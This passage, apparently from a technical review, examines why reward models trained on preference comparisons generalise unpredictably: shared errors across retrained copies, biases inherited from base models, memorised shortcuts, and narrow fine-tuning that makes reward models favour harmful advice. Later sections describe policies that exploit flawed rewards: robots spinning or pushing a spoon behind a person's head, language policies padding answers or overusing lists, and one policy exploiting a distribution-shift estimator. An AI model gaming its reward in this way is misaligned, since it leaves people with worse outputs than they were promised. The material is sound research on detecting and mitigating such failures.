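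The main evidence against a general link between distribution shift and disagreement comes from *WILDS*, by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020). They assembled ten datasets with realistic shifts, such as tumour images from a new hospital or wildlife photos from new cameras, and trained each model at least three times. Accuracy, or a similar measure, fell on every dataset, but the spread between copies was usually about the same with and without the shift. Leaving out two datasets, they report an average standard deviation of 2.6 points on shifted data and 2.0 points on data without the shift, but the individual results in their table average to 2.2 and 2.1 points.

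Three runs give a poor estimate of spread. If the results are normally distributed, the estimated standard deviation will be less than half the true one about 22% of the time. Koh and colleagues measured the spread in average performance, which can stay small while individual predictions differ widely, as the ObjectNet experiment shows. This matters for reward models because best-of-$n$ selection and reinforcement learning depend on the scores of individual responses.

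The two datasets left out of the average are also the ones where the spread clearly increased. On one of them, CivilComments, where the task is to identify toxic comments, the standard deviation was 0.1 points for average accuracy but 3.6 points for accuracy on the worst-performing demographic group. Koh and colleagues excluded it because results on a small group naturally vary more. That is reasonable, but a rare group also has little influence on the training loss, so networks can differ more in how they treat it. D'Amour and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in a study of skin-condition classifiers by randomly shuffling the patients' skin-type labels. Chance could easily explain the extra spread for one skin type ($p = 0.29$), but less easily for another ($p = 0.03$).

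Even so, Koh and colleagues give two plausible reasons why underspecification might have been less of a problem in WILDS. One is that every dataset has several training domains, such as different hospitals or cameras. A shortcut that works in one hospital may fail in another, and a network that relies on it would then have a higher training loss. The equivalent for a reward model would be training on comparisons from several sources. If good answers have more citations in only one source, a network that scores answers by their number of citations will be less accurate on the training data.

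The number of domains fits this explanation only loosely. Among the eight datasets in the average, the two with the fewest domains (five hospitals and 23 countries) had by far the largest spreads on shifted data, and the two with thousands of domains had the smallest. But the first two also had the largest spreads on unshifted data, so something else about them may be responsible.

The other reason is that Koh and colleagues used a validation set with its own distribution shift to choose training settings and decide when to stop training. For the wildlife photos, the training, validation and test sets all came from different cameras, which favours settings that work on unfamiliar cameras. Eisenstein and colleagues, by contrast, chose their reward models' checkpoints using ordinary validation data.

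Such a validation set doesn't always help. Koh and colleagues found that using one gave results on shifted data at least as good as using ordinary validation data, but they cite an earlier study of other datasets that found the opposite. Building one is also easier for new prompts than for policy-induced shift. A developer who trains a reward model on chat can set aside some comparisons of code, but can't collect judgments of an optimised policy's responses until optimisation has begun.

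### Errors that every copy shares

Retraining can't reveal an error that all the copies make. Write the score from copy $i$ as

$$r_i(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(x,y) + e_i(x,y),$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward, $b$ is the error common to every copy and $e_i$ is the error specific to that copy. The difference between two copies is $e_i - e_j$, so $b$ cancels. If ten copies all score a response between 2.9 and 3.1 when its true reward is 0, they agree almost perfectly and are all wrong by about 3 points.

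Copies of a reward model that learn from the same data are likely to share errors. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) cites evidence that reward models favour certain keywords, flattery and length regardless of quality. Eisenstein and colleagues tried to correct errors by combining reward models, but some errors were common to every model.

Which errors the models share depends on what the experiment varies. Banerjee and colleagues' ten heads all use the same features, so an error caused by a missing feature affects every head. Changing the pretraining seed can expose some of these errors, and comparing base-model families can expose others, such as the slight preference for text from a reward model's own base model that *RewardBench 2* measured.

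Copies can also agree on something the data don't determine. If the earlier reward $a \cdot \text{quality} + b \cdot \text{length}$ is trained on pairs that differ by the same amount in quality as in length, the loss depends only on $a + b$, so each step of gradient descent changes $a$ and $b$ equally. Copies that start with both at zero will all end near $a = b = 0.5$, whatever the order of the pairs. Unlike the quality-only reward, they will all prefer the longer but worse response in the earlier example.

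If $a$ and $b$ start at random values instead, training never changes the gap between them. How much the copies disagree therefore depends on how widely the starting values vary, not on the comparisons.

D'Amour and colleagues show the same thing with a simulated epidemic. Early case numbers are enough to estimate how fast infections are growing, but not to separate how easily the disease spreads from how long people stay infectious. Different combinations of the two fit the early data equally well but give peak infection numbers that differ by orders of magnitude. The combination found in training depends on the starting point, so choosing starting points from a different range changes the distribution of forecasts.

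For this reason, D'Amour and colleagues call their test a conservative indicator of underspecification. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) likewise distinguishes all models with nearly the best loss from the subset that a particular training procedure can reach. Retraining can produce only models from that subset. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) recommends varying the data and training settings as well as the seed, for example by training each copy on a different random sample of the dataset. This would expose errors that depend on a few unusual comparisons. But if the raters prefer longer answers, nearly every sample will contain that preference, and the copies will still agree.

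## What decides between rewards that fit equally well

Retrained copies of a reward model often agree even on inputs where the comparisons don't determine the score, so something else in the training procedure must determine it. Differences between seeds are random and so don't explain the agreement, but the base model, the form of the output and accidents of data collection push every copy in the same direction.

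The simplest case is a reward model that keeps the base model's features $h(x,y)$ fixed and trains only the final layer's weights $w$. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, work out how one training step on a comparison changes the score of some other response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$:

$$\Delta r(\bar x, \bar y) = \eta\, g\; h(\bar x,\bar y)^\top \big(h(x,y_c) - h(x,y_r)\big).$$

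Here $\eta$ is the step size and $g$ is the probability the reward model currently gives to the wrong choice. The other response's reward increases if its features align better with those of the chosen response than with those of the rejected one. The base model determines which responses count as similar to the examples in the comparisons.

In the earlier case, every preferred answer is both accurate and full of citations. Suppose one base model's features for the two answers in each pair differ by 1 in accuracy and by 3 in citations. If both weights start at zero, every training step changes them in the ratio 1 to 3. Each weight is then multiplied by its own feature, so citations account for 90% of the gap in score. This reward model will score a false answer with citations above an accurate one without. If another base model has the two differences reversed, its reward model will score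 the accurate answer higher, yet both reward models can fit the training pairs perfectly.

Ordinary training also changes the features, so the formula is only a guide to what happens in a full-sized reward model.

### The base model

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used exhaustive token search to look for differences of this kind. They give a reward model a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and score every token in its vocabulary as the complete answer, so the search can't miss the highest-scoring one-token answer. In earlier work with this method, a reward model based on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest. Another reward model from the same developer, trained on the same comparisons but based on Meta's Llama, scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

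To measure this more systematically, they used a dictionary in which psychologists had sorted words into agency (achieving individual goals) and communion (forming and keeping relationships). They tested ten leading open reward models on 54 versions of the prompt, half about the best thing and half about the worst. On the prompts about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. On the prompts about the worst thing, the pattern reversed.

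The effect was moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations, and only relative, since both groups of models had more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring tokens. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.7 and 2.3. Model size could also have contributed, because three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters and none of the six Llama-based models had more than 8 billion.

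The difference exists before any reward training. Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to the same words as answers, and found the same difference in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions.

They also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. Maximising a reward $r$ with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ turns a model $\pi_1$ into one proportional to $\pi_1 \exp(r/\beta)$. Working backwards, the reward that would turn $\pi_1$ into $\pi_2$ is

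$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x).$$

The raw log ratio is misleading for tokens that neither model would ever produce. A token with probability $10^{-9}$ in one model and $10^{-12}$ in the other has a log ratio of 6.9, but the difference has no practical effect. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. Of the 85,517 tokens compared, "Freedom" scored highest for the change from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, and "Love" scored second to last, ahead of only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model (1 to 70 billion parameters) with a Gemma model (2 to 27 billion), so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

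None of this proves that a reward model inherits the preference, because developers remove the layer that produces those probabilities. A training experiment provides stronger evidence. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings, and ran the token search every 1,000 steps. With about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over about the first 4,000 of 9,578 steps, and then stopped narrowing.

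They repeated this with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, Unified Feedback. More data reduced the difference between Llama and Gemma, and roughly 100,000 comparisons largely removed it. The choice of dataset mattered little.

That threshold doesn't carry over to other base models. A reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B had an even stronger communion preference than the Gemma-based one. After training on 106,000 comparisons from the Skywork data, its gap hadn't narrowed and may have widened slightly.

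Two public reward models, one based on Llama and the other on Gemma, still had a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers had kept the original language-model output and added a penalty to preserve its abilities, which may also have preserved the base model's preferences. Christian and colleagues didn't test that explanation. They fixed the random seeds in their own training, so their experiments don't show how much the gaps would vary between runs. However, their models showed the same split as the public ones, which is unlikely to have happened by chance.

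### A linear head or the model's own probabilities

A language model can score responses without a new final layer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train a policy directly on comparisons, uses the log ratio $\beta \log(\pi_2/\pi_1)$ from above as the reward, where $\pi_1$ is the model before training and $\pi_2$ is the model being trained. Razin and colleagues show that this design generalises differently from a linear head, even when both use the same data, loss and starting network.

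One-token answers and fixed features make the reason easy to see. The language model has a vector $u_v$ for each token $v$, and the probability of $v$ is a softmax of $u_v^\top h(x)$. If raters prefer "Yes" to "No", training increases

$$\log \pi(\text{Yes} \mid x) - \log \pi(\text{No} \mid x) = (u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}})^\top h(x).$$

Because the softmax denominator cancels, training changes only the vectors for "Yes" and "No". "Sure" and "Never" did not appear in training, so their vectors and the ratio between their probabilities don't change. Their rewards both start at zero and move by the same amount, so they stay equal. Razin and colleagues prove that accuracy on such unseen tokens stays at exactly 50%, counting ties as half right, however long training continues. A linear head can rank the pair correctly if the base model's features for "Sure" resemble those for "Yes".

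The log-probability reward can do worse than chance on longer responses. Probabilities sum to one, so making one wording more likely can take probability away from other wordings that fit the same context. Razin and colleagues wrote four responses agreeing with a statement and four disagreeing, trained both kinds of reward model to favour agreement, and tested them on paraphrases. The linear head ranked every pair correctly. The log-probability reward was right about 2% of the time, although it was perfect on the original wording.

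They then trained both designs on ordinary datasets, starting from six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with three seeds for each. The table gives average accuracy.

| Training data | Test data | Linear head | Log probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
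| Maths | Held-out maths | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The maths result from another benchmark is the clearest support for the theory. The two designs were equally accurate on held-out problems, but only the linear head still worked when the solutions to similar problems were worded differently.

The chat results are more mixed. Under paraphrasing and translation, the linear head dropped 8.7 points and the log-probability reward only 4.4. Razin and colleagues would attribute part of this difference to the log-probability reward already doing badly on held-out chat responses, which also use new wording. They don't explain why the log-probability reward did 10 points better than the linear head when the subject changed from chat to maths and code. A developer who expected that kind of shift might reasonably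 choose the log-probability reward.

A rival explanation is that the log-probability design is harder to train because it has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Learning to recognise good answers evidently didn't require learning to write them. The log-probability reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the linear head, even though its underlying language model couldn't produce a single correct route.

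The proofs assume fixed features, and the 50% result also assumes that responses are one token long. The experiments had neither restriction, so they are better evidence about practice than the theorem is.

### Shortcuts from data collection

Several rules can predict a dataset's labels, some of them only because of how researchers collected the data. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) investigated which rules reward models learn and which comparisons they have to memorise individually.

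They measured memorisation by training with and without each comparison:

$$\text{memorisation} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(\text{correct}) \mid \text{in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p(\text{correct}) \mid \text{held out}\big].$$

If reward models give the human choice a probability of 0.9 when the comparison is in their training data and 0.4 when it isn't, the memorisation score is 0.5. A score near zero means that the reward models either learn the choice from the other comparisons or fail to learn it even when they train on this comparison.

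For each of two datasets, Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 reward models on different subsets. Each comparison was left out of five subsets, along with all the same user's other comparisons, so that a model couldn't learn the user's tastes from those. They then fitted a separate small network to predict the scores from features of the responses, users and ratings, and measured how much each feature contributed to its predictions.

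In the PRISM dataset, users compared responses from 21 chatbots. The strongest predictor of memorisation was which chatbot wrote each response. The reward models were not given the chatbots' names, but they could detect style. They learned to favour the chatbots that people usually favoured, and did much worse on unseen comparisons where a less popular chatbot had won. Style is a reasonable guide to quality within PRISM, but a new chatbot could write in a popular style and still give bad answers.

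The other dataset, Community Alignment, used one chatbot for every response, which removes this shortcut. Memorisation there was high for users with at most a secondary education. Almost all of these users came from a second wave of recruitment, and Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English or their topics, so they attribute the result to the collection wave. But nearly everyone in the second wave belonged to this education group, so the data can hardly separate the effect of education from that of the wave. These users may instead have had different preferences.

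The reward models also relied too much on length and compliance. In unseen comparisons, they favoured longer, more complex responses, including when people preferred the shorter one. They generalised easily to comparisons where people preferred the response that did what the user asked, but had to memorise those where people preferred a refusal.

This suggests how a reward model can keep using a shortcut despite training comparisons that contradict it. The model can score responses by length and memorise the comparisons in which a short response won. Its training loss will then be as low as that of a model that learned why those responses were better. Once the model scores the preferred response in a memorised comparison 5 points above the other, $g$ in the formula above is only 0.7%, so that comparison has almost no further effect on the weights. Memorisation doesn't help with new comparisons,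 so the model still scores those responses by length.

Verhoeven and colleagues trained for three passes through the data, even though accuracy on held-out comparisons peaked after one. This probably exaggerates memorisation compared with normal practice. Five held-out runs per comparison also give noisy estimates, and the feature analysis shows associations rather than causes. A smaller experiment that replaced the 1-billion-parameter model with a 3-billion-parameter one led to the same conclusions.

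### Learning a broad rule from narrow data

A dataset restricted to one subject doesn't show whether the preference in it extends to other subjects. If raters always prefer harmful medical advice, a reward model might learn to reward only harmful medical advice, or harmful advice in general. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* tests which it learns.

Puri and Prakash started with two of the strongest open reward models, based on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, which their developer had trained on 26 million comparisons. They fine-tuned each on 1,000 comparisons about either medicine or personal finance, with the harmful response labelled as the better one. The two responses in a pair were similar in length and in how much they hedged. A different language model wrote the 799 test pairs, so a reward model couldn't succeed by recognising the style of the model that wrote the training pairs.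 Before fine-tuning, neither reward model scored harmful advice above sound advice on any test pair.

After medical training, the Llama-based reward model scored the harmful response higher in 86.0% of pairs from the seven other subjects, which included legal, career and relationship advice. After financial training, the figure was 97.3%. The Qwen-based model behaved similarly.

The effect was weaker on open-ended questions and varied much more between them. On 800 pairs built around eight general questions, the Llama-based model favoured the harmful response 16.9% of the time after medical training and 36.9% after financial training, compared with 23.7% and 51.0% for the Qwen-based model. The effect was strongest on a question about a husband, where it ranged from 69% to 100%, and almost absent on one about historical figures. The reward models therefore seem to have learned something broader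 than bad medical advice but narrower than harm in general.

The formula for fixed features suggests why training might favor the broader rule. Suppose harmful and sound medical answers differ by 1 on a general feature for bad advice and by 0.3 on a feature specific to bad medical advice. Training changes the two weights in that ratio, so the general feature supplies 92% of the resulting gap in score. Two legal answers that differ by 1 on the general feature would then be scored almost as far apart as the medical answers. The paper cites a related finding by Soligo and colleagues, who showed that a narrow solution exists in language models but that the general one achieves a lower loss for the same size of weight change.

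To check whether any narrow fine-tuning would have this effect, Puri and Prakash trained a control on 1,000 medical comparisons in which both responses were sound and the preferred one was politer. It favoured the harmful response in 9.5% of the advice pairs and 0.1% of the general ones. Flaws in the control may explain the 9.5%. Its politer responses were longer, less specific and more hedged, and the harmful responses in the advice test were also more hedged than the sound ones. When the researchers trained all the weights instead of a small set of added ones, the control's figure for the advice pairs rose to 19.4%.

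The control also helps show what changed inside the network. The score is the product of the lengths of $w$ and $h$ and the cosine of the angle between them. In the Llama-based model, these lengths were about 1 and 145, so near a right angle, a one-degree change moves the score by about 2.5 points. Before fine-tuning, sound advice was about 15 degrees closer to $w$ than harmful advice was, and scored 37 points higher. The politeness control shrank this difference to 1.2 degrees, with sound advice still closer, while harmful training reversed it, leaving harmful advice closer by 1.1 to 1.4 degrees.

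Most of the shrinkage had happened by the tenth of 63 training steps, before the preference reversed. The vector $w$ moved by less than half a degree, even though it was free to change, so nearly all of the effect came from the features. This suggests that even brief fine-tuning may not leave a base model's features intact. The researchers haven't shown that the shrinkage is necessary for the reversal.

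The same comparisons had less effect on the underlying language models:

| Share of advice pairs favouring harm | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0% | 88–98% | 0% | 92–96% |
| Language model, DPO | 25% | 67–71% | 23% | 30–31% |
| Language model, imitating harmful responses | 25% | 54–56% | 23% | 46–47% |

The paper concludes that reward models are more vulnerable than language models, but its table doesn't measure the two on the same basis. It scores a language model by the average log probability of each response's tokens, whereas DPO trains the change in log probability from the starting model. Training could have raised the probability of every harmful response relative to the sound one, and the language model could still favor the sound one because it favored it before training. Computing the reward from the log ratio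 between the trained and starting models would test the two designs more fairly.

An ordinary benchmark wouldn't have revealed the damage. On *RewardBench 2*, the Llama-based reward model fell from 83.8% to 78.5% after medical training and to 79.0% after financial training. Both versions still scored higher than the Qwen-based model without either kind of training, at 77.9%.

### Whether more comparisons would help

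As in the quality–length example, more data can remove a bias only if the comparisons contain information about it. The Llama–Gemma result may fit this rule even though preference datasets contain few one-word answers to questions about the greatest thing ever. Ordinary responses can also differ in how much they stress ambition or family, so comparisons between them may contain information about this bias.

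Developers have deliberately changed training data to stop reward models from favouring long answers, and in some models this overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems, using correct solutions in a short version of about 170 words and a padded version of about 480. An older model favoured the padded solutions. Several newer models, whose developers had curated their data to remove that preference, favoured the short ones and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

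The bias against hedged answers has proved more persistent. All five reward models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with an admission of uncertainty. When the correct answer began with such an admission, their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Three of the five came from the same training pipeline as the reward models in the harmful-advice experiment, so a very large dataset evidently didn't prevent the bias. If raters favour confident answers, collecting more of their judgments will reinforce it.

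More training data has also brought modest gains on *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences. An earlier Llama-3.1-8B reward model from the developer Skywork, trained on about 80,000 comparisons, scored 64.7 on average. Its successor, trained on 26 million comparisons with the same base model, scored 68.0. Switching the successor's base model to Qwen3-8B raised the score to 70.0. The change of base model therefore added 2 points, compared with 3.3 for more than 300 times as much data, although Skywork also changed how it selected the comparisons.

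## What happens when a policy optimises one of these reward models

A reward model that misjudges one response in 1,000 is nearly harmless on a random sample of responses, but optimisation favours the responses that the model overrates. Suppose a policy gives a confident but false answer once in 1,000 attempts, and the reward model scores that answer above everything else the policy writes. A developer who generates 16 responses and keeps the highest-scoring one will get the false answer 1.6% of the time. With 64 responses the figure is 6.2%, and with 12,500 it is practically 100%. Scoring one good response in 1,000 too low does much less damage, because selection usually takes another good one.

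### How far optimisation moves a policy

For best-of-$n$ selection, the size of the shift has a simple formula. Let $F$ be the fraction of the policy's responses that score lower than a given response. Selection multiplies that response's probability by about $nF^{n-1}$, which is $n$ at the very top and close to zero for most of the rest. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected responses gives

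$$\mathrm{KL} \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

or 1.84 nats for $n = 16$ and 3.17 for $n = 64$. Eisenstein and colleagues give this as an upper bound, because repeated or tied responses make the true value smaller. The reward model's accuracy doesn't appear in the formula. A reward model that scored responses arbitrarily would move the policy just as far as a perfect one.

Reinforcement learning can go much further. It usually maximises the reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting policy. The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's original probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. Suppose the reward model overrates a one-in-a-million response by 2 points and scores everything else 0. With $\beta = 0.5$, the response becomes 55 times as likely, which is still very rare. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy produces it 99.8% of the time. Real training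 may never sample such a response, but it can also reach the response gradually, through milder versions that score a little above average.

The KL penalty limits improvements as well as errors. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that a policy should move far from its starting point when the reward model is right. To test how well the penalty works, researchers need to know the true reward, so many replace human raters with a large "gold" reward model. The gold model labels comparisons, a smaller reward model learns from those labels, and the gold model then scores the resulting policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) introduced this method. As the policy moves away from its starting point, its gold score first rises and then falls, even while the smaller model's score keeps rising. Adding a KL penalty raised the smaller model's score at a given distance but did not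 measurably improve the gold score, so the penalty seems to have done little more than stopping earlier would have.

How far a policy can safely move depends on how much data the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

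where $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards and $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log(pM)$, moving further brings no benefit and risks overoptimisation. Ten times as many comparisons would therefore justify only about 2.3 more nats. With $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling on the gain by 37%.

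Their experiments fit this well. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 8,192 responses for each of 128 new prompts. The peak gold score grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, although $\log M$ fitted about equally well for the smallest reward model. The good fit is a little puzzling, because the proof assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, so comparing two recipes would reveal nothing about a third. Neural reward models are useful only because comparisons do carry information about other responses. The experiments also used the gold model to find the best $n$, which a developer with only a learned reward can't do.

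### Accurate reward models and failing robots

Simulated robots offer a cleaner test because researchers can write down the true reward exactly. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) studies three tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot must bring a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, scratch a spot on a person's arm.

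They took an expert policy for each task and replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones, which gave 324 trajectories of very different quality. They used the true reward to label the better trajectory in every pair, which gave 52,326 error-free comparisons. They fitted a small reward network to these comparisons, then trained a new policy on the learned reward for a million steps. The table compares this policy with one trained on the true reward, with results averaged over three seeds.

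| Task | Test accuracy of learned reward | Success rate: trained on learned / true reward | Learned score: trained on learned / true reward | True score: trained on learned / true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% / 83% | 45 / 3 | −43 / −6 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% / 99% | 277 / 124 | −27 / 129 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% / 97% | 17 / 10 | −47 / 248 |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the failing policy above the successful one. Weak reinforcement learning therefore wasn't the problem, because better optimisation of that reward would not have favoured the successful policy.

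In the Feeding task, let $d$ be the spoon's position along a line through the mouth, negative in front of the face and positive behind it. The part of the true reward that depends on distance is $-|d|$, which is highest at the mouth. Most trajectories approached from the front, where $-|d|$ equals $d$, so a network that rewards $d$ itself is right about nearly all of the data. The learned reward had almost the same slope on both sides of the mouth. It therefore kept rising beyond the mouth, where the true reward falls, and the policy learned to push the spoon towards and even behind the person's head.

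In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun as fast as it could. High speed correlated slightly with reward in the training data, so the network gave it a small positive weight. At ordinary speeds this weight hardly affected the score, but spinning produced speeds far outside the usual range. The same reward model correctly ranked a folded, non-spinning arm below one that reached the target.

Speed is what Tien and colleagues call a distractor feature, an input that plays no part in the true reward. Removing all the distractors greatly improved the Reacher policy, and performance fell almost linearly with the number left in. Removing them didn't help in Feeding, where the main error involved the spoon's distance from the mouth, which affects the true reward. Leaving out relevant inputs was also harmful. In another Feeding experiment, hiding the information about the food cut success from 97% to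 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth without keeping the food on it. A policy that also lacked this information but was trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time.

Noisy labels made the policies worse while leaving test accuracy high. In one case, a reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy led to a worse policy than a reward model trained on less data with 98.5% accuracy. Tien and colleagues also measured the learned rewards' distance from the true reward with EPIC, which ignores potential shaping and scale. On the training states, a reward learned from Bradley–Terry raters was closer to the true reward than one learned from error-free labels (0.136 against 0.165). On the states the policies visited, it was further away (0.164 against 0.130). In the tabular theory, this kind of noise is useful because it reveals the size of the gaps between rewards. Here the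 raters disagreed with the true ranking in only about 3% of pairs, so most gaps were probably too large for the noise to reveal much.

A larger network showed the same pattern. Its predictions were closer to the true reward than a smaller network's on the training states (0.210 against 0.233) but further from it on the policy's states (0.707 against 0.598). More capacity steadily improved the policy only in Feeding with the largest dataset. Penalising the policy for leaving the reward model's training distribution did not help either. The penalty relied on a second network to estimate how far the policy had moved from that distribution, and the policy seems to have exploited that network's errors as well.

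High accuracy is not always misleading. More data helped in Feeding, where success rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with the full set, although success in Itch Scratching stayed near zero. In HalfCheetah, a running task whose true reward depends mostly on forward speed, the largest dataset produced a learned reward that scored the better policy higher. The accuracy figures are also less impressive than they look, because the test trajectories again ranged from expert to completely random, so many pairs must have been easy to rank.

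### Combining several reward models

If separately trained reward models make different mistakes, a developer can train several and combine their scores. The simplest rule takes the mean. More cautious rules take the lowest score, or subtract the standard deviation from the mean so that responses lose points when the models disagree. The table applies these rules to three invented responses.

| Response | Scores from five reward models | True reward | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
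|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| B | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The mean ranks A above B because one model badly overrates A, while the two cautious rules rank B above A. All three rules rank C highest, even though it is the worst response, because every model overrates it.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of five T5 reward models, taken from those that often disagreed about the best response. The members of some ensembles differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, and the members of others differed in their pretraining seeds. Each ensemble selected the response with the highest mean score from 64 candidates for TL;DR and 32 for Helpfulness. The next table shows how often the selected response beat one from the starting policy, according to a larger T5 reward model.

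| Task and size | Single reward model | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220M | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| TL;DR, 770M | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| TL;DR, 3B | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpfulness, 220M | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Helpfulness, 770M | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Helpfulness, 3B | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Varying the pretraining seed helped more in every row, but the gains were moderate. The ensemble of five 770M models with different pretraining seeds did about as well as a single 3B model on TL;DR and slightly better on Helpfulness, with slightly more parameters in total. The choice of rule made little difference, and the mean was usually the best or close to it.

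With reinforcement learning, ensembles reduced overoptimisation but didn't always prevent it. On TL;DR, with an ensemble of five 220M models that had different pretraining seeds, lowering the KL penalty from 0.5 to 0.03 raised the larger model's score for the policy from −0.96 to −0.34. Lowering the penalty further to 0.01 reduced the score to −0.82, compared with −1.78 for a policy trained against a single reward model. These figures may be too favourable, because the larger model was trained on the same comparisons as the smaller models and could share their mistakes. Judgments from Google's PaLM 2, which wasn't trained on those comparisons, showed more cases where stronger optimisation made responses worse.

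The policies' responses also revealed errors that every ensemble member shared. In Helpfulness, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the human data, but roughly half of the policy's responses after reinforcement learning against the ensemble. In TL;DR, summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original post, although raters had only slightly preferred length or copying. In the factual-consistency task, summaries became shorter and dropped their numbers, presumably because making fewer specific claims leaves fewer chances to be wrong. Ensembles of either kind barely helped there.

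The lists are the oddest case because they were equally common among preferred and rejected responses, so the models can't have learned to favour them from a simple correlation in the labels. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty well for responses near the boundary between good and bad, but that all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data.

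### Why an earlier study was more optimistic

Two months earlier, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) had reported that ensembles practically eliminated overoptimization. The main experiments used five 44-million-parameter reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human raters. When ensembles selected the best of up to 12,500 responses (8.4 nats), the final gold score was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model. The improvement reached about 75% when the team flipped 25% of the labels.

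They tested the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Under best-of-$n$ selection, the gold score never started to fall with the last two rules, but it did with the mean when the labels were noisy. Overoptimisation was harder to control under reinforcement learning. The last two rules reduced it, but preventing it also required a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance considerably.

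The source of the labels probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Coste and colleagues used the same gold model to label the comparisons and to judge the results, so any quirk in its preferences counted as correct. Human raters may favour long answers for bad reasons, and every member of an ensemble can learn that bias. Randomly flipped labels have no such pattern, so each network fits them somewhat differently, and averaging removes this kind of error.

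The two teams also optimised differently. Coste and colleagues tracked the gold score over a 3,000-step training run, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy roughly to convergence for each KL penalty. Eisenstein's team argues that a policy partway through a run may not yet have the highest learned reward possible at its distance from the starting policy, and so may not have fully exploited the reward model. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unclear.

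Banerjee and colleagues multiplied the KL penalty by the variance instead of subtracting the variance from the score, so a policy is penalised more for moving towards responses on which the reward models disagree. They trained 80 policies with this method and 80 with an ordinary penalty, using GPT-2 and their ten reward heads. A separate reward model scored 5% of the variance-aware policies below the starting policy, compared with 29% of the ordinary ones. The method made bad outcomes rarer but hardly changed the average score. Their proof that it reduces this risk assumes that the reward models' errors average zero and are independent from one response to another, so it doesn't cover cases where the reward models all overrate lists.

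### Preparing for the worst reward that fits

Taking the minimum of five scores is a rough version of the worst-case rule that Zhan and colleagues use to choose a policy. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, apply the same idea to any decision that depends on the reward, by minimising the worst-case loss:

$$\min_{x}\ \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\ L(r, x).$$

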